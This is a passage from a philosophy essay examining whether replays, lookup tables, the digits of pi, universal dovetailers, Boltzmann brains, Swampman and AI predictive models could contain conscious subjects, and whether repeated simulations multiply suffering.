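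Gidon and colleagues also assume that whether one neuron causes another to fire depends on the mechanism that actually operates. If causation instead required that the second neuron would have stayed silent without the first, the clamp would remove the causal links too, because it would have made the second neuron fire anyway. The assumption seems reasonable, since a match that starts a fire causes it even if somebody was standing by with a lighter. The case is also cleaner in a simulation than in living tissue, where neurons are noisy and the clamp would have to keep injecting small currents to cancel the new noise and restore the old.

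Integrated information theory implies that the clamp reduces consciousness, because on this theory consciousness depends on what a system could do. Even a brain in which every neuron is silent can have a high Φ if the neurons could still affect one another. Supporters of the theory can therefore reject the first premise of the argument against counterfactuals, so the paradox doesn't refute them. They have to accept that switching on a device that never acts can dim someone's experience, but this is less strange than the theory's implication that a silent brain can be conscious.

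### What the replies mean for pi

Several replies are meant to keep a role for computation without letting idle machinery affect experience. In 1991, Eric Barnes replied to Maudlin that a machine computes only if its input is an active cause of its output. On his view, Olympia isn't computing, despite having the right responses, because the water in the troughs doesn't make the arm do anything during the run.

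Colin Klein, whose videotape analogy appeared at the start, gave a related reply in 2008 based on dispositions. A disposition is a tendency that something has because of its makeup, as a glass tends to break because of how its molecules hold together. On Klein's account, a machine computes when its parts change according to their own dispositions, and unused equipment elsewhere isn't required. So the two-bit machine with six entries missing could still be running its program for the one input it can handle.

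Klein later added a different objection, which Standish summarises. Olympia resembles an oracle machine, a theoretical computer that can consult a source of ready-made answers. Olympia's answers come from Klara's earlier run, so Olympia isn't performing the kind of computation we should expect to produce experience. This describes Olympia well, but it applies less well to the pi program, which computes every digit without consulting such a source. To exclude that program, we have to add that it is computing digits of pi rather than the states of a brain, which again depends on how the states come about.

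Kanai and Ma require the parts that support the alternatives to contribute to the actual run. In the two-bit machine, the register that holds y would have responded if somebody had changed y, and it also helps produce the next state at every step. The copies of Klara support Olympia's alternatives but contribute nothing to the actual run. Kanai and Ma describe Olympia's arm as the idle part, but in Maudlin's design the arm moves and the copies stand still. Their reply works once this is corrected.

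Kanai and Ma's answer works less well against Bishop. While the input stays at 0, the register for y is active, but the part of the circuit that would flip the bit for an input of 1 may never switch. If the whole circuit counts as one component, it is active and its alternatives count. If each transistor counts separately, some are as idle as the copies of Klara, and so are many of the silent neurons in a brain. Kanai and Ma therefore need a principled way to decide what counts as a component, and they leave that question open.

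The digits of pi don't depend on how this turns out. The disputed cases have either the causal links or the right responses, but not both:

| Device | Each state helps to produce the next | Would respond correctly to changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-bit machine | yes | yes |
| Same machine with unused entries deleted | yes | no |
| Same machine with an inactive clamp | yes | no |
| Small Olympia | no | yes |
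| Replay | no | no |
| Matching digits of pi | no | no |

The views that experience depends on causal links, on responses, or on both all rule out the program that prints pi. The many-worlds reply also rules it out, because the program prints the same digits in every branch where it works correctly, and a change in John Smith's neurons wouldn't alter the output.

The exception is a functionalist who keeps the first premise, holds that Olympia has a toothache, and concludes that the arm alone must have one. This view is consistent, but the arm only puts the right symbols in the right places in a fixed order, as a printer does with the digits of pi. A functionalist who accepts it no longer requires either the links or the responses, and so could exclude pi only because of its encoding or its origin, if at all.

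## Tables, stored results and shortcuts

If a float in Olympia moved, a copy of Klara would take over and run the program to find the right response. A machine could also store every right response without being able to work out any of them.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block designed a machine that replies by looking up stored conversations. He used it to refute the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might choose the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person's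 second sentence, it picks from the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on.

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who seems brilliant until someone discovers his method.

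Nobody could build the machine. Block assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The visible universe contains only about 10⁷⁹ hydrogen atoms, according to Cutrona's *Zombies in Searle's Chinese Room* (2005). Block argues that logical possibility is enough, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

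His argument is about thinking, and a thing might feel without thinking. But his reason for denying that the machine thinks is that it only searches a list and prints a line, which seems an equally good reason to deny that it feels anything.

### Where the table came from

Yudkowsky (2008) asks in *GAZP vs. GLUT* how anyone would get such a table. GLUT stands for "giant lookup table" and GAZP for "generalized anti-zombie principle", which is roughly the idea that if you trace talk about consciousness back to its causes, you generally find something conscious.

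Even a table for conversations of twenty remarks, with ten words each and a vocabulary of 850 words, would need 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. The entries would be extraordinarily unlikely to all be humanlike by accident, so Yudkowsky asks how the table was made. The obvious answer is that somebody ran a simulated brain on every possible input, which would have created a vast number of people, some of them in extreme pain. The table would then be like a mobile phone, which can talk about consciousness because there is a conscious person on the other end. If someone instead picked the table out of an enormous bin of random ones, whatever recognised it as humanlike was probably conscious.

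The two-bit machine's table, which has 63 entries for six displayed values, could be made by running the registers or by tossing coins. Running the registers on every input history carries out all 32 possible runs and takes 62 updates, one for each entry after the first. A single run takes five. Coin tosses would produce the same table about once in 2⁶³ attempts, or 9 quintillion. Anyone who found a correct table could therefore be almost certain that something had computed it, but a table made by coin tosses would work exactly the same way.

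The inference is good evidence about a table's past, but it doesn't show whose mind was involved. Block's programmers only imagine what Aunt Bertha would say, so she never lives through the conversations in their table. Cutrona gets his table by putting a man called Zhang in a room and recording his replies to every possible sequence of messages, resetting him before each one, so Zhang does live through them all. A table full of screams could therefore come from someone who suffered or from a skilled novelist who imagined the suffering.

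Yudkowsky's method also needs a rule for where to stop. A brain that talks about its inner life is improbable too, and tracing that improbability back leads to natural selection, which has no mind. Stopping at the brain because brains are conscious requires already having some other way to tell what is conscious.

Yudkowsky also considers a table that somebody obtained by pure chance. He thinks it wouldn't be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. Block likewise says that a machine produced by a cosmic accident would be as unintelligent as his own, since its processing would be just as elementary. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post accepted that a table could be conscious. But if Block is right about the processing, a table has no mind whatever its origin, and any suffering happened while somebody was making it.

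Pi had no such earlier stage. Its digits follow from arithmetic, and the person who thought up the example is the only one whose mind was involved in choosing the stretch that matches John Smith's brain.

### Shrinking the table

A commenter on asr's puzzle imagined finding a gigantic table in space that gives the result of torturing John Smith's brain for any length of time. Does he suffer when somebody points a telescope at the right entry? The commenter then made the tables smaller:

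- one table for each major region of the brain, with people passing the results between tables at short intervals
- one for each group of neurons
- one for a generic neuron
- one with four lines for a logic gate, which somebody consults over and over to work out the whole circuit

The last of these is an ordinary simulation, done slowly. Anyone who thinks a computer could have experiences should accept that this one could too, because any logic gate's behavior can be written as a short table. The commenter guessed that with tables for the whole brain or for large regions, any experience happens once, when somebody computes the tables. With tables for neurons, each new run probably involves some experience.

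A device could use a lookup table and still pass the same tests as the original two-bit machine. It could keep x and y in two registers and look up every update in the eight-entry table of the machine's rule. It would pass because changing x would change which entry it read next. The 63-entry table fails because its entries already contain the results of all those updates.

Replacing two connected neurons with one lookup table removes the signal between them and keeps only its effects. Each such merger removes only a few links, and no particular merger looks like the point where experience would stop.

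Storage limits a lookup table to surprisingly few inputs. Each extra on-or-off input doubles the size of the table, so 20 inputs need about a million entries, and 300 need more entries than there are atoms in Cutrona's universe. Cutrona supposes that a neuron receives signals from 5,000 others, so a complete table for one neuron would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁵ entries, more than Block's list of conversations. Simulations avoid such tables by calculating a neuron's response from a formula. It would be odd, though, if experience depended on this storage limit.

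A computational functionalist can still distinguish simulating a mind from merely outputting its states, but where they draw the line depends on which causal links they think matter. If experience depends on neurons affecting one another, replacing each neuron with a lookup table preserves it, but replacing whole regions doesn't. If only the signals between large regions matter, a table for each region might be enough. The digits of pi don't qualify whatever size of part matters, because even the tables for regions use one another's results, whereas no digit is looked up using the digits before it.

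### Recomputing a state or reading a copy

Another participant in the discussion described a computer that combines simulation with replay. At each step, it chooses at random whether to calculate John Smith's next state from the present one or read a stored copy. Its memory goes through the same states either way, and no outside observer can tell which it did. The participant objected that any moral distinction between calculating and reading the states would depend on a choice with no physical consequences.

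An engineer with access to the processor could tell whether the computer was reading a disk or updating trillions of simulated synapses, because these are different physical events. Changing the present state would also reveal the difference, because the change disappears as soon as the computer reads a stored copy of the next state. If a fair coin toss decides at each step whether the computer calculates the next state or reads a copy, the chance that the change still has an effect after ten steps is at most 1 in 1,024.

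The computer calculates about half of the 3,000 millisecond steps in John Smith's three seconds, but the longest unbroken run of calculated steps is typically only about 11. If a single step can contain some experience, John Smith may have about half the experience he would have in a full simulation. If an experience requires 50 milliseconds of unbroken causal links, he almost certainly has none.

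Someone in the discussion compared starting this machine to playing Russian roulette. If calculating the states would hurt John Smith, it is wrong to take the risk, even if nobody can find out afterwards whether it happened. The same person thought that making the stored copies was already wrong, since that required a full simulation. A machine that always read a copy would be replaying the states, and if the copies had come about by accident, it would be in the same position as the program that prints pi.

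### Skipping the states in between

The stored copies in that machine came from calculating every state in turn, but there may be ways to produce the states without ever doing that calculation. In *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre tells a story about a djinn, a powerful spirit, who wants a human to suffer over and over. The djinn believes a simulated mind is as good as a real one, so it simulates the human and the surroundings in full quantum detail, one small step at a time.

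This is exhausting, and the djinn realises that there is a shortcut. Quantum mechanics allows it to write the state of the whole system as a sum of states with definite energies:

ψ(t) = c₁e^(−iE₁t/ħ)φ₁ + c₂e^(−iE₂t/ħ)φ₂ + …

Here ψ(t) is the state at time t, and each φ is a state with a definite energy E. Each c is a fixed complex number, which you can picture as an arrow, and the factor after it turns the arrow at a steady rate. The constant ħ converts energy into a rate of turning. Finding the energy states takes an enormous calculation called diagonalisation, but the djinn has to do it only once. It can then work out the human's state at any time by turning the arrows and adding up the terms, without computing the states in between.

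The two-bit machine has a shortcut of this kind. While its input stays at 1, it cycles through 00, 01, 11 and 10. Dividing 1,000,002 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so after 1,000,002 steps from 00 the machine is in the same state as after two steps, which is 11. This calculation gives the state without working out all the ones before it.

The djinn now worries about whether computing only a tenth of the states would make the human suffer a tenth as much, and whether one state would be enough if the human remembered suffering in it. Perhaps the suffering happened during the diagonalisation, or even when the djinn chose the equations, before it computed anything. But then imagining a slightly different starting state that leads to extreme happiness would create that happiness just as easily.

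Counting the states doesn't seem to answer the djinn's question. If we list only every second state of the two-bit machine, we get 00, 11, 00, 11, which would also fit a machine that flips both bits at once. Listing every fourth state gives 00, 00, 00, which would fit a machine that does nothing. Leaving out states makes it harder to tell what process the list describes, but that isn't the same as making an experience weaker. A single state with a memory of pain isn't clearly an experience of pain, since the memory would be there even if nothing had come before it.

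Writing down more states wouldn't create experience if experience requires each state to cause the next. The djinn gets every state from the arrows and the time, so changing one of its answers has no effect on the others. Someone who requires causal links can therefore say that the human suffered in the first, step-by-step simulation but not in the list of answers. If the states alone are enough, the defender of that view has to specify how many are needed.

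The energy states depend on the matter and the laws it follows, not on how the human starts out, so the suffering is unlikely to occur in the diagonalisation. The same energy states could be used to compute a happy life, with different arrows.

The djinn's most difficult remaining worry is that diagonalisation only rewrites the same physics and so shouldn't make any difference. It doesn't change the human being described, but it greatly changes what the djinn does. In the new form, each arrow turns without affecting any other, and the neurons' effects on one another appear only when the djinn adds up the terms. Chalmers's requirement that the parts of a state occupy separate regions would rule this out, because no group of arrows corresponds to a single neuron. The same equation would also describe a real brain and its surroundings if nothing outside disturbed them, but the separate parts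 of a real brain are neurons, which do affect one another.

### Hiding a simulation among rocks

*Morality of Doing Simulations Is Not Coherent*, a forum post from 2016, uses a similar mathematical trick. Someone deciding how to treat you simulates the hour after each possible action, including torture, and keeps only a number rating the result. Many people would object to simulating the torture, so the person adds a snapshot of some rocks to the snapshot of you, runs the combined data forward, runs the rocks forward separately, and subtracts that result from the first. The combined data supposedly describe nothing that could feel anything, but the subtraction still gives the right answer.

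The trick requires the simulation to be linear, meaning that running a sum gives the same result as running its parts separately and adding them. The two-bit machine meets this condition if its input stays at 0 and XOR is used for both adding and subtracting. Let 01 stand for you and 11 for the rocks:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| You and the rocks combined | 10 | 01 | 10 |
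| Rocks subtracted | 01 | 10 | 01 |

This is encryption again, with the rocks as the key. Several people replied that the combined simulation still contains you, evolving alongside the rocks, and that subtracting the rocks at any moment recovers your state. They seem to be right, because the linearity that makes the trick work also preserves every step of the torture. This reply doesn't work against Aguirre's djinn, which never computes the steps in between.

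The post's author then asked people to imagine a gradual series of simulations, from one that clearly has no consciousness to one they would object to, and to say where consciousness begins. The commenter hairyfigment answered that consciousness comes in degrees, as anyone can tell from falling asleep. The author accepted this, combined it with an approach based on how much information about the person a calculation generates, and marked the post as solved and invalid.

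The author was right to withdraw the argument but didn't need to appeal to degrees of consciousness, because a series without a sharp boundary can still have clear cases at both ends. Another reply went too far in the opposite direction. It claimed that any simulation that gets the correct result simulates the mind in some form, but Block's machine also gets the correct results.

### Whether the route matters

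A few philosophers accept what that reply implies about Block's machine. Michael Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* defends a form of input-output functionalism, the view that systems with the same inputs and outputs, related in the same way, have the same mind whatever happens in between. His example is a human body controlled by a huge set of spreadsheets. Each sheet lists every possible pattern of sensory signals and, for each pattern, the signals to send to the muscles and which sheet to open next. Pelczar thinks this system would have a mind indistinguishable from that of the person whose brain it replaced.

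Pelczar argues first about beliefs and desires, which we ordinarily think of as the direct causes of behaviour. He says that the way the brain's outputs depend on its inputs directly governs behaviour. He adds that evolution selected brains mainly for the behaviour they produce, however they produce it. But the brain's internal wiring, rather than its tendency to give certain outputs, may cause the behaviour, and beliefs may be part of that wiring. Pelczar grants that the argument from evolution isn't decisive and that his opponents could win if they had a good reason to require more than inputs and outputs.

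Pelczar then rejects their reasons, one of which is that the spreadsheets are fixed in advance. He imagines a demon with a notebook who puts his brain into each new state based on its earlier states and present input, and says he would still have all his beliefs. Perhaps he would, but his brain would still go through its usual states, which the spreadsheets leave out.

Another reason is efficiency. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, held that intelligence has to avoid searches that grow exponentially. Pelczar replies that warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to control their temperature, but they still control it. Likewise, a wasteful mind could be a mind. This seems right, and Block also rejects efficiency as the test. He says instead that his machine lacks the richness of processing that intelligence requires, though he admits he can't say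 exactly what this richness is.

To address experience, Pelczar adapts Chalmers's argument about silicon chips. He imagines replacing only the visual cortex with spreadsheets and adding a switch that changes between the spreadsheets and the original cortex. Flipping the switch doesn't change the brain's overall inputs and outputs, so according to Pelczar it doesn't change the person's beliefs either. The person would still believe that their vision hadn't changed, and he thinks a sane and sober person couldn't be wrong about such a dramatic change.

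Unlike Chalmers's chips, which copy the internal organisation of the neurons they replace, Pelczar's spreadsheets copy only the results. Pelczar's argument therefore depends on his earlier claim that beliefs consist of relations between inputs and outputs. Someone who rejects that claim can say the switch changes some of the person's beliefs about what they see, even though their reports stay the same. Mallah's objection to Chalmers applies here too, since a person may fail to notice a change because the part that would have noticed it is missing.

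Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, objects that a theory of consciousness based only on inputs and outputs is trivial. Experimenters judge whether someone is conscious from what they say and do, so the theory's predictions could never disagree with the evidence. This is a reason to doubt the theory's scientific value, but an untestable theory can still be true. Hoel also argues that theories based on internal mechanisms face the opposite problem, because replacing the mechanism without changing any reports would make their predictions disagree with the evidence. But anyone who agrees with Block will say that the reports stop being good evidence once a table produces them.

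If Pelczar is right, a complete table of John Smith's responses would have a mind even if it came about by chance and nobody had ever computed it. But his view doesn't support the idea that the digits of pi contain a subject. The digits match the internal states of John Smith's brain, which Pelczar considers irrelevant. A stretch of pi that matched the signals to John Smith's muscles as he screamed would be closer to what the view requires, but it wouldn't be enough, because the digits would stay the same if the torturer stopped.

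## Whether intention or accidental origin matters

The match between the digits of pi and John Smith's brain is incidental to what the program does. "Incidental" can mean that nobody intended the program to produce a mind, or that the program never carries out the process its digits describe. Both are true of the pi program, so it is easy to credit one with a verdict that depends on the other. In other cases they come apart:

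| | The process runs | Only the states appear |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody intended a mind** | A deliberate simulation of John Smith's brain | A program meant to simulate him that only replays a recording |
| **Nobody intended a mind** | A program that runs his brain's computation as a by-product | The digits of pi |

In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) describes a deliberate simulation. He treats life after death as a technological problem. Somebody would record how a person's neurons are connected and how their synapses behave, then load the data into a computer large enough to simulate a paradise.

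Suppose a technician means to run a simulation of John Smith in paradise but opens the wrong file, and the computer replays a saved afternoon instead. The technician and the family believe that John is enjoying himself, but their belief has no effect on the machine, which is only replaying a file. Someone who thinks a replay has no subject won't change their mind on learning what the technician intended.

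Intending to create a mind isn't enough to produce one, and it doesn't seem necessary in general either, because natural selection produced human minds without intending anything. Still, some facts about the things people make depend on intentions. A flat stone's weight doesn't depend on what somebody uses it for, but whether it is a doorstop does. If minds in computers were like doorstops in this way, a program could contain one only if somebody meant it to.

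### A program that runs every program

The universal dovetailer is a program that runs all possible programs by giving them turns. It can't finish one before starting the next, because some programs never stop. Standish credits Bruno Marchal with inventing it. In Schmidhuber's version, the first program on a list of all programs gets every second step, the next program gets every second one of the steps that remain, and so on:

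| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If program 3 were Kanai and Ma's two-bit machine, and each update took one instruction, its bits would go from 01 to 10 at step 4 and back to 01 at step 12. Seven instructions from other programs would run in between, but they wouldn't affect those bits.

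Schmidhuber imagines a Great Programmer who runs every computable universe in this way. The creatures in these universes don't notice the waiting, just as Egan's simulated man doesn't. The program is very short because it doesn't have to describe any particular universe, and the Great Programmer needn't be able to recognise the living things that appear. Standish concludes that if computationalism is true, the dovetailer produces every possible experience. Yet somebody could write a dovetailer just to look for a short program that solves a maths problem.

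A dovetailer differs from a program that prints Champernowne's number. That number contains all 1,024 strings of ten bits, including the 960 that don't describe any five-state run of the two-bit machine. The dovetailer's copy of the machine, given every possible input, produces only the 64 real runs. Unlike a printed list, this copy would also respond if somebody changed x between its turns.

The dovetailer's output doesn't reveal this difference. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) explains how to interleave the histories of all computable universes in a single string, with a simple rule for recovering each one. Any finite part of that string also appears in Champernowne's number, so a program that only counts would eventually print it without running any of the universes.

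The dovetailer also runs programs that only print things, including one that computes pi, one that counts, and one that contains a complete recording of John Smith's three seconds. The dovetailer therefore produces cases from both columns of the table, and its author may have intended none of them. If there is a subject in the program that simulates John Smith and none in the program that prints his recording, intention can't explain the difference.

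Searle and Lerchner would deny that either program contains a subject, but they would say the same of a deliberate simulation, so intention makes no difference for them either.

In practice, a dovetailer is unlikely to run long enough to simulate a person. Under Schmidhuber's schedule, a 20-bit program first runs at a step whose number has more than 300,000 digits. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a faster schedule, in which a program of length l gets 2ⁱ⁻ˡ instructions in phase i. A 20-bit program gets one instruction in phase 20 and eight in phase 23, and by the end of phase 23 the dovetailer has carried out at most about 17 million instructions in total. But each extra bit of program length roughly doubles the delay, so a 1,000-bit program can take more than 10³⁰⁰ times as long as it would alone.

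### Brains that form by chance

Chance might also produce a brain directly. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) discusses cosmological models that predict "observers who randomly fluctuate out of a thermal bath" instead of evolving after the Big Bang. If particles move at random for long enough, some will eventually form a human brain with memories of a childhood that never happened.

In some models, these Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, which suggests that you are probably one. Carroll argues that such a theory can't be both true and justifiably believed because, like the dust theory, it undermines its own evidence. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) replies that with the right starting assumptions, even observers who know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains would consider themselves ordinary observers, so the brains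 are no reason to reject a model. This dispute is about what to believe, and both sides seem to assume that a brain could form by accident and still have experiences.

*Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) distinguishes "long brains", which last, from "brief brains", which exist only for a moment and should be far more common. Suppose a long brain happens to form in the same state as John Smith's brain partway through the torture. Its neurons then act on one another as his did, until they run out of oxygen. The brain's first state is an accident, but the later ones follow from it by the ordinary laws of physics. This is a clear example of a process that runs without anybody intending it.

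A brain that exists only for an instant has no later states, so whether it feels anything depends on whether an experience can be that short.

The closest physical equivalent of the pi case would be a series of 3,000 brief brains, each of which formed by chance and happened to match the next millisecond of John Smith's torture. In both cases, no law of physics produces the later states from the first, as it would in a long brain. By asr's estimate, one state takes 9.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. If we treat those bits as random, a long brain requires one accident with a chance of 1 in 2^(9.6 × 10¹⁴). The series requires 3,000 such accidents in a row, which multiplies the exponent by 3,000. Physicists don't calculate the rate this way, but the comparison shows how much less likely an accident at every step is than a single accident at the beginning.

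### Predictors that contain people

A more realistic way to create a mind unintentionally is to try to predict one. Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), worries that an AI built to model the world might form models of people that are themselves people. He compares this to the history of astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' movements with combinations of circles that looked little like the solar system. Later astronomers calculated how simplified versions of the planets moved from moment to moment, accurately enough to deduce Neptune's existence from the orbit of Uranus.

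The best way to predict a person might likewise be to follow a detailed model of that person from moment to moment. If asked, a good enough model of Yudkowsky would say that it was Yudkowsky and that it seemed to have experiences, for much the same reason as he does. An AI might try millions of these models and discard the ones that made bad predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "mind crime" for harm to minds inside a computer.

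A predictive model leaves out detail and treats many things as abstract probabilities. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows whether this would prevent it from being conscious. A part of the model labelled "abstract" is still there in the computation, and it may interact with the other parts as a conscious system requires.

That reply is a good reason for caution, but accurate predictions alone don't make a model a person. Insurers can predict how many of their customers will break a leg without simulating any bones, and Block's machine gives a person's answers by looking them up. Yudkowsky's argument works only if the most accurate model would copy enough of how a brain works. This is plausible for detailed predictions about a person in unfamiliar situations, since tables of answers soon become impossibly large, but less so for predictions about what most people will have for breakfast.

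Yudkowsky wants a test he calls a nonperson predicate. It must return 1 for every person but can return 0 or 1 for anything else, so a 0 guarantees that a program is not a person. For example, a test could return 0 for programs with less than 1,000 bits of memory and 1 for all others. It would return 0 for the two-bit machine, but 1 for a weather forecasting program or a record-setting pi program. Several such tests can be used together, because a 0 from any one of them is enough to show that a program is not a person. Yudkowsky says he has no nontrivial ones.

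Some tests clearly fail. A test for whether anybody meant to create a person would return 0 for exactly the models that worry him. A test for whether a program's output describes a mind would return 1 for the digits that match John Smith's brain, which the definition allows, but it would return 0 for the program that computes pi by simulating a mathematician. That program may contain a subject even though it prints only digits.

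Butnaru points out that running a program to test whether it simulates a person might create that person, and adds that the test itself must not commit mindcrime. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, another commenter suggested that an AI could consider a model's mathematical properties without running it. The ban would then apply only to certain ways of examining a hypothesis, which makes sense if the danger comes from carrying out a process rather than describing it.

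One reader pointed out that writers are told to be cruel to their characters, and wondered whether an author's imagination might be detailed enough to create a person. The reader thought it probably wasn't, but was less sure about future AI authors. An author may intend a character to suffer without intending any real suffering. But if imagining the character involved running a mind, the intention to write fiction wouldn't make that mind any less real.

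### Swampman

There is still a serious case that origin matters. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. Nobody can tell the replica, Swampman, from Davidson. It walks to his house, seems to recognise his friends, and appears to write philosophy articles.

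Davidson thinks Swampman can't recognise anyone, because he has never met anyone. The sound "house" means nothing when he makes it, because he never learned the word. Davidson doesn't see how Swampman can have any thoughts. However, he doesn't think an accidental origin rules out thought forever, because Swampman only needs time to acquire a history of dealing with houses and people.

Davidson builds on Putnam's argument about two people who are in the same physical state. One learned the word "water" where there was water, and the other learned it where there was a different liquid that looks the same. They make the same sound but are talking about different liquids. What words and thoughts are about therefore seems to depend partly on how people acquired them.

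Teleological theories of content appeal to a longer history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates them with a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. According to Ruth Millikan's theory, the brain state that makes the frog snap means that food is present, because such states helped the frog's ancestors eat when food was present. On this view, a state's meaning depends on its function, which depends on what earlier states of the same kind did. Swampman has no ancestors, so his states have no functions and no meaning.

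Many philosophers find this hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* mentions an informal survey in which Swampman was the main reason the author's colleagues didn't accept such theories. Millikan and Karen Neander answer that the intuition is mistaken. In 1700 people could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but no such thing was possible. David Papineau answers that the theory is about the actual world, which has no Swampmen. This limit protects the theory, but it also means the theory would imply little about an imaginary match in pi.

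### Whether history affects pain

These arguments are mostly about meaning. If Swampman trips and shouts "My leg hurts", Davidson can deny that the words mean anything, but Swampman may still be in pain. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* allows for this, describing Swampman as possibly having no mental states "except perhaps phenomenal states" (experiences).

Experience and meaning may not be easy to separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and this looks like a state that is about something. Neander and Papineau hold instead that a being could have experiences without having any states that are genuinely about things.

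Fred Dretske takes the opposite position. In effect, he argues as follows:

1. What an experience is like depends entirely on what it represents.
2. What it represents depends on the function of the state that represents it.
3. That function depends on history.
4. Swampman has no such history.
5. So Swampman has no experiences.

Dretske defends the first step for perception in *Experience as Representation*. Skokowski explains in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind* that Dretske connects thoughts with functions that an animal acquires by learning, and experiences with functions that it inherits. According to Davidson, Swampman would gain thoughts over time, but Dretske's view seems to imply that he would not gain experiences, so he could use the word "pain" correctly for forty years without ever feeling pain.

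The conclusion follows from the steps, so rejecting it requires rejecting one of them. Some philosophers reject the third, because they define functions by what a part contributes to an organism now. Michael Tye's mixed view, which the course handout *inverted earth* (2009) mentions, uses evolution to explain the content of experiences in evolved creatures but allows a different explanation for other creatures. One can also reject the first step, because even if a burned nerve represents damage only because of what such nerves did in the past, it doesn't follow that the past makes the burn hurt.

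Critics of teleological theories also point to real cases that resemble Swampman. One example is the first animal born with a mutation that gives it a new kind of pain. The pain makes it avoid a danger, so it survives and passes the mutation on. Its offspring have the same nerves and avoid the same danger, but they inherited the mutation after selection had a chance to favour it. If experience requires a history of selection, the offspring feel the pain and their parent doesn't. Yet the new state had to be useful to the parent before selection could favour it, and the difference in history doesn't affect how the parent or its offspring behave.

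If you learned that lightning had created you in a swamp last night, you should stop trusting your memories, but you would hardly doubt that you had a headache. Dretske could reply that Swampman would be just as confident that he had a headache, and would be wrong. But if only creatures with the right ancestry have experiences, then, strangely, a headache proves that you have ancestors, and you could rule out being a Boltzmann brain by feeling pain. History seems more likely to affect what experiences are about than whether they occur, although the view that it affects whether they occur is at least consistent.

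### What a history requirement would change

Even if Dretske is right, a subject can exist without anyone intending it. Evolution has no intentions, yet the creatures it produced have the history he requires. His requirement would exclude long brains, which are Swampmen without bodies, and perhaps a program that happened to start with a complete copy of John Smith's brain.

Requiring that experience depend on functions acquired through selection wouldn't clearly exclude everything the dovetailer runs. Some of its programs might simulate whole universes in which creatures evolve, with ancestors and inherited functions. A defender of the requirement could insist that only selection in the physical world counts, but would need a reason that didn't already assume simulated creatures feel nothing. An AI's model of John Smith also has a relevant history, because the AI developed it in response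 to him and kept the versions that predicted him best. It's unclear whether that history gives the model's states the functions that experience supposedly needs, especially if those functions must be inherited.

A deliberate simulation based on a scan would probably have the strongest claim, since its structure comes from a brain that evolved. But the recording that the technician loaded by mistake has the same ancestry, because every state in it comes from a simulation based on John Smith's scan, and it is still a recording. The theories that require a history treat it as a condition on states that already do something in an organism, such as making a frog snap, and none of them treats the right ancestry as enough. The digits of pi have neither the process nor the ancestry, so a history requirement could only add a reason to deny that there is a subject.

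## How much such a case would matter, and who would be to blame

In *Reality+*, Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that simulates people under torture to study their reactions. He thinks this would be horrific if the simulated people are conscious and perhaps acceptable if they aren't, because he holds that consciousness is what makes a being matter morally. Peter Singer sets a stricter condition, the capacity to suffer or enjoy things. Anyone in John Smith's position meets both conditions, so a machine that contains such a subject contains a victim. It is harder to say whether running the machine twice is twice as bad, or whether a victim could exist only in part.

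### Running the same states again

In scenario B, somebody simulates ten seconds of John Smith's torture over and over. A hundred runs might add up to a thousand seconds of pain, or the last ninety-nine might add nothing because the same experience has already happened. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical states produce two experiences or one. Duplication is the view that they produce two, and Unification is the view that they produce one.

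Bostrom defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would create no further agony, and torturing someone would cause no new pain if a brain in exactly the same state already existed in a distant galaxy. In an infinite universe, which Bostrom considers quite likely, chance would produce every possible brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody could cause or prevent any experience.

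Bruno Marchal (2008) called this wishful thinking. He has a point, since a view can have terrible consequences for ethics and still be true. He holds that all experiences occur but some histories are rarer than others, and he thinks this is enough to preserve ethics. But if repeating a run makes its history less rare, repetition matters after all.

Bostrom's other argument is about evidence. The radiation left over from the Big Bang has a measured temperature of 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments will measure 3.1. We can trust our measurement because, if 2.7 is the true value, far more observers will get 2.7 than 3.1. But under Unification, each exact experience occurs only once, however many observers have it, so the false readings would be as common as the true ones.

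Zuboff, the main opponent Bostrom found, imagines in *One Self* (1990) that you and your duplicate exchange bits of your bodies until you have swapped places. He argues that one person has both bodies throughout. Bostrom replies that one person could still have two experiences, so Zuboff's argument doesn't establish Unification.

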